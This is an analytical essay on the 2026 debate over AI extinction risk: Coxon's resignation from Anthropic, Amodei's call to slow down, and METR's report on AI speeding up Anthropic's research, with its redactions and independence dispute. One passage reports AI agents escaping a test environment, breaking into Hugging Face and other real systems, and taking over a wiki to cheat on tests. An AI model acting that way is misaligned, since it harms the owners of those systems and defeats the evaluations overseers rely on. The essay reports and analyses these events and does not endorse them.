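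An early example looks more like Leicht's prediction than McCoy's. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, by March 2026 Trump had begun to accept some regulation in response to public discontent. His plan made gestures towards child safety and protecting communities from higher electricity prices, but it also encouraged building data centres rapidly and sought to override state AI laws. McCoy could fairly answer that no organized coalition had helped shape the plan.

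Allies also bring their own reputations. Senator Bernie Sanders visited Soares and Yudkowsky at MIRI in February 2026 and later convened experts to discuss existential risk. Mowshowitz, in *AI #166*, welcomed this and hoped that the question would not become partisan. If voters come to see extinction risk as Sanders's issue, Bannon's support may become harder to keep. Irreplaceable, a newer group founded by veterans of the climate movement, planned a national walkout for 20 October 2026 to demand a freeze on AI. Lovely discloses in his newsletter that he sits on the group's board and is giving it his share of the royalties from his book on AI, so he is now a participant in this dispute as well as a reporter on it.

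### The attack on Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reported that officers found in his backpack a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence".

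The attack isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because a frightened man can be right or wrong about what frightens him. It might be evidence that warnings of extinction drive people to violence, but one case can't show how often that happens. If, to use invented figures, one of the 10,000 people on a campaign's chat server attacked somebody, the other 9,999 would have attacked nobody, even if the campaign had made its members a hundred times more dangerous than other people. Anyone can join a public server, so 34 messages are also weak evidence of what PauseAI's organizers believed or encouraged.

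Transformer suggested that someone who accepts the book's title might see arson as the lesser evil. But the book's argument doesn't support this. If everyone dies when *anyone* builds superintelligence, burning down one executive's house achieves nothing, because the other companies will carry on. This is why Soares wants governments to control the chips.

It is more reasonable to hold people responsible for what they say themselves. The Center for AI Safety had earlier hired Sherman to lead its public engagement, and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Transformer reported that podcast clips had surfaced in which he said people should respond to the race by going to the AI companies' labs and burning them down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut the companies' work down. The center was judging Sherman by his own words, and it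 had good reason to worry that someone might take them literally.

People in AI safety condemned the attack, while many commenters on Reddit and Instagram joked about it or cheered. Those comments are a poor sample of public opinion, but they suggest that some people already hated AI executives for reasons unrelated to extinction. The attack did not become the main argument against the AI safety movement. Six months later, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #189* that opponents were attacking anyone associated with AI safety, and that their main target was still effective altruism.

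## Warnings from company insiders in 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the thread had more than 125 million views, a count that can include repeat views by the same person.

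Coxon added nothing to the argument, which Bostrom had set out in a 2014 book and Yudkowsky and Soares had set out again a year before the thread. He was also little known. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he had barely any online presence and wasn't a major figure even among San Francisco's safety advocates. Personal fame therefore doesn't explain the attention he received.

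### What Coxon and his colleagues claimed

Much of Coxon's thread was about what people inside the companies think. He wrote that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, in his view, but they trusted nobody else to be careful, so they felt they had to win the race themselves. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he later told WIRED that his Anthropic colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity".

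He was more restrained about existing systems than some headlines suggested. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, because the worst they could do was hack into things and damage infrastructure. He feared a later system that would improve itself faster than people could supervise it, and told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. In his interview with Axios, he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, but he expected companies under pressure to cut corners. He suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

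Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His post had 37.2 million views when *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced it two days later. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, also backed the thread, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". The presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god", according to Prospect.

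The 10% estimate should not have surprised her so much, since the median in AI Impacts' latest survey was also 10%, although that question set no ten-year limit. People inside the companies don't agree on a number either. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% unless governments regulate or the companies slow down together, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Hubinger and Williams both work at leading companies, yet their estimates may differ by a factor of seven, so working at such a company evidently doesn't settle how likely extinction is.

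### Why so many people listened

Coxon knew what the people who train the models say to each other, which Yudkowsky and Soares could only infer. Gary Marcus considers extinction by 2030 a fantasy, but he accepted Coxon as a witness to the thinking inside OpenAI and Anthropic and treated Hubinger's reply as corroboration. That thinking was already partly public, since Altman and Amodei had signed the extinction statement in 2023, but many people had dismissed their signatures as marketing. It is harder to dismiss an employee who says publicly, as his company prepares to sell shares on the stock market, that it has no plan for the central problem.

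A single resignation is still weak evidence of danger. In a large field, a few people would probably quit in alarm even if the danger were imaginary, just as each side of the fight over SB 1047 could find famous scientists to support it. The number of insiders who share the worry is more informative. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which is better evidence that concern about the pace of AI development is common, though signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than quitting a job.

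Coxon left Anthropic after four months and so gave up his stock, which employees don't own until they have stayed for six. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported this for Axios. It is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, because someone trying to inflate a company's value doesn't first give up his share of it. He still holds equity in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, but earlier researchers who quit over safety had typically waited until their stock vested. The sacrifice can't explain why the thread took off, because Hubinger had already replied and the story had reached television by the time Mills published on the evening of 9 September. The report probably helped keep the story in the news by answering the most obvious objection.

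Recent events had also made the claim easier to picture. In July a group of OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The weekend before Coxon resigned, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it as a base for cheating in tests. In the week he resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security testing. Coxon called incidents like the Hugging Face attack "warning shots". In 2014 Bostrom had to ask his readers to imagine agents doing things on other people's computers that their developers had not intended. These incidents are real examples of that, though they don't show that AI could kill everyone.

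Prospect suggests the thread may have been the final straw for a public already uneasy about AI and its effects on daily life. This is plausible but hard to test, partly because the incidents must have caused some of the unease. The best comparison is with earlier departures. Hinton, who had much more prestige than Coxon, left Google in 2023, and other researchers had quit OpenAI and Anthropic in disputes over safety. They too had inside knowledge, and some had given up good jobs, yet according to the Hindustan Times, no earlier warning had frightened so many people so quickly. This suggests the change in circumstances mattered more than anything about Coxon himself.

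Organized help also contributed to the panic. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. A network of safety researchers at non-profits quickly spread his posts, and some of their groups have funders with ties to effective altruism. But much of the same network had promoted Yudkowsky and Soares's book a year earlier without a comparable panic, so its efforts alone do not explain this one.

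If this is right, someone else from the same company might have had much the same effect that week. Coxon had little personal status, but reporters could call him an "ex-Anthropic researcher", and the name of a company known for caution gave his warning the kind of credibility that Hinton's name had given such warnings in 2023.

### Builders as the default experts

Prospect's writer was dismayed that journalists had asked so little about where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. Most of them seemed to assume that the people who make a technology know best what it will do. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thinks reporters too readily believe people in the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and either ignore the critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe,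 who studies science policy at University College London, adds that if governments write rules for "a future fantasy", they will neglect the technology that already exists.

Marcus made a more precise version of this complaint. He accepted that Coxon knew how to train a model and could testify to his colleagues' state of mind, but argued that Coxon had no special knowledge of how wars work, or of how a hostile machine would get from wanting to kill everyone to doing it. Marcus said he had never seen anyone in Coxon's camp address that step in a sophisticated way, and he thought the relevant part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book was weak. He blamed the media for rarely saying which of Coxon's claims fell within his expertise.

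Marcus's distinction is right, and it applies to everyone else too. An epidemiologist can say how hard it would be to infect a whole population, but not what a model in 2028 will be able to design. A linguist can say whether a chatbot understands its own sentences, but that may matter little if it can still break into a hospital's computers. No profession covers the whole argument, so an editor following Bender's advice would question several kinds of expert about different steps. These would still have to include people at the companies, because they sometimes have evidence that nobody else can see. For example, by October Anthropic had finished training three models it had not released.

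Other critics attacked Coxon personally. Marcus, who disagrees with Coxon about extinction, said people had lied about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and that a thread had cast him as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus also found it absurd that someone had called Coxon an entry-level employee, because Coxon had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Both supporters and critics called Coxon a whistleblower, a label he rejects because he revealed no company secrets.

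Some AI enthusiasts saw Coxon's exit as part of a coordinated plot to win global regulation that would favour the biggest companies. His thread fits that theory poorly, since it accused two of those companies of behaving irresponsibly. The help he received is a good reason not to count every account that repeated his claims as independent confirmation. But it casts little doubt on his description of what his colleagues believe, because several of them confirmed it under their own names.

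### Agreement from executives, refusal from Trump

Four days after the thread, Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He wrote that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. As a first step, he wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and he promised Anthropic would do so even if the others did not. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call to slow down, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

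Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but it isn't clear how far the resignation prompted his essay, since that summer's incidents had already given him reason to write one. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Beijing dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering", and President Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the United States needed.

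In 2023 Yudkowsky's prediction got a laugh in the White House briefing room. In 2026 tens of millions of people read a similar prediction, and the head of a leading AI company largely agreed with it. The president responded to the general alarm but refused to impose any limits. At the end of September Anthropic and several competitors signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so the executives still decided how to act on their own warnings.

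### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

While Amodei was calling for a slower pace, METR was measuring how fast his company, Anthropic, was progressing. From mid-August to late October, METR's researchers examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, reviewed data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

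The main public evidence is the trend in Anthropic's capability scores, each of which combines many test results for one model. METR plotted these scores by date and found that from October 2025 they rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, mostly because staff use Claude as an assistant. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace had doubled from 1 to 2, it would be about 1.2 without AI.

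The estimate depends a good deal on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports how much it changes when METR analyses the benchmarks differently or adds other companies' models. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a single jump in ability, which can look like a faster trend. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives his alternative figure.

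| Basis | Estimated pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x, and 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |
| Trend in Anthropic's own scores | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5–2.8x) |
| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9x |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4x |
| Ord's allowance for one bigger training run | 1.4x |

Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were only the part Anthropic had let it publish. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. All of these figures concern tasks that are easy to grade, though, and nobody knows whether messier work has sped up as much.

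The employees' own impressions are harder to use. In informal polls, those with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double the figure from a few months earlier. If they were all doing 12 times as much useful work, the company's progress should have more than doubled, unless something other than their labour was limiting it. METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck, though it wasn't confident. The employees may well have overestimated their productivity, or done a lot of extra work that made little difference.

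OpenAI published its own research later in November. According to Mother Jones, it contained richer data than METR's report and showed only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. OpenAI still found AI help valuable, since many of its employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day.

### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but called it a trade-off. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement, in which he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster and make the risks worse.

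METR did not judge whether the redactions were commercially justified, but said that most of the missing information was very high-level. Just learning which broad approach is working can help a competitor a great deal, so this doesn't refute McCandlish. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* made a more damaging reply. HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers* quotes him as finding it "pretty rich" that Anthropic cited the danger of others going faster when it did not appear to be slowing down much itself.

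Because so much of the argument was missing, the public mostly had to take METR's word for its finding. METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development much more closely. In August it reported publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. The gap of 0.03 is not reassuring, because METR could only place the speedup between about 1.3 and 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it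 plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

80,000 Hours reported that by the start of December, Anthropic had stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed a line it had set for itself. The company had said it was evaluating the implications, but not what it would do about them.

### The dispute over METR's independence

If readers have to take METR's word, they need to know how far it depends on Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) had argued in September that METR was too close to the company and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought that METR would probably have to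 recuse itself under the rules for accountants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, though a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

METR has some good answers to doubts about its independence. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, and none of its staff held Anthropic equity when it wrote the report. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, which METR disclosed. METR has since tightened its rules so that anyone in that position would have to withdraw from the work.

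AI companies give METR access to their models and free use of them, which METR also relies on for its own research. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is more independent financially than operationally. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though Anthropic concedes that pooled or government money would be better.

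It is unclear which way any bias would have pushed METR's result. Friendship with Anthropic's staff might make researchers reluctant to say that the company had understated its own acceleration, yet METR did say so. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so it might also have been happy for investors to read that its progress had doubled. People who have long feared recursive self-improvement may be too quick to find it, though the best evidence against this is that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Gyges's objection is strongest on METR's lack of power, which does not depend on anyone's good faith. METR could measure the pace and describe the redactions, but it could not slow the company down or make it publish more.

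### Alarm among researchers, laughter elsewhere

The report frightened many safety researchers who were already worried. Ryan Greenblatt, who now works at METR, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and said he had been "seriously wrong". Shlegeris put the chance that a company would build superintelligence within a year at about one in three, and thought AI would then probably take over. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones called this view an outlier even among people who fear extinction.

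Greenblatt's statement is the most informative of these because he had committed to a number beforehand and then admitted that it was too low. The reactions are not independent, however, because everyone was responding to the same report and the field is small. (Ajeya Cotra of METR, who issued a similar warning, is married to Christiano.) Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised mainly that so many people were surprised. He pointed out that the companies had been saying openly that their secret information was alarming, and that they were right.

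Sceptics who take AI seriously could point to OpenAI's smaller estimate. They also doubted that the money and computing power behind recent progress would keep growing, and that better test scores would lead to equal gains in real applications.

Many people outside the field doubted that the researchers believed their own warnings. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx at which the audience laughed at the question of why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other. Wennerberg assumes that the researchers are sincere and blames their manner for the disbelief. He writes that he would be out of his mind with fear if he thought there was a 10–50% chance of extinction next year. Hubinger announced his estimate as if it were a fun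 fact, while Shlegeris buried a 20% chance of death, enslavement or severe disruption within a year in a long, careful post.

On this view, people judge a warning by whether the speaker behaves like someone who believes it. Coxon passed that test by leaving, while Hubinger failed it by staying, although he had a reason to stay if he thought he could make the company safer. Researchers can't easily fix this by sounding more frightened, since visible panic would make them less credible to the officials and engineers who expect scientists to be calm. Wennerberg finds Stop AI activists, some of whom have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, much easier to believe, but he also says they seem to have been driven a little mad. He also suggests that the researchers secretly enjoy imagining the apocalypse, but nobody can check this, and it would not make their warnings wrong.

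The researchers' manner is probably only part of the explanation. Greenblatt and Shlegeris know METR's staff and trust their judgement, so the report could change their minds even without its best evidence. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that might have persuaded the people laughing at Marx's talk. They had come to hear a critic of the industry, and most of them probably had no opinion of METR.
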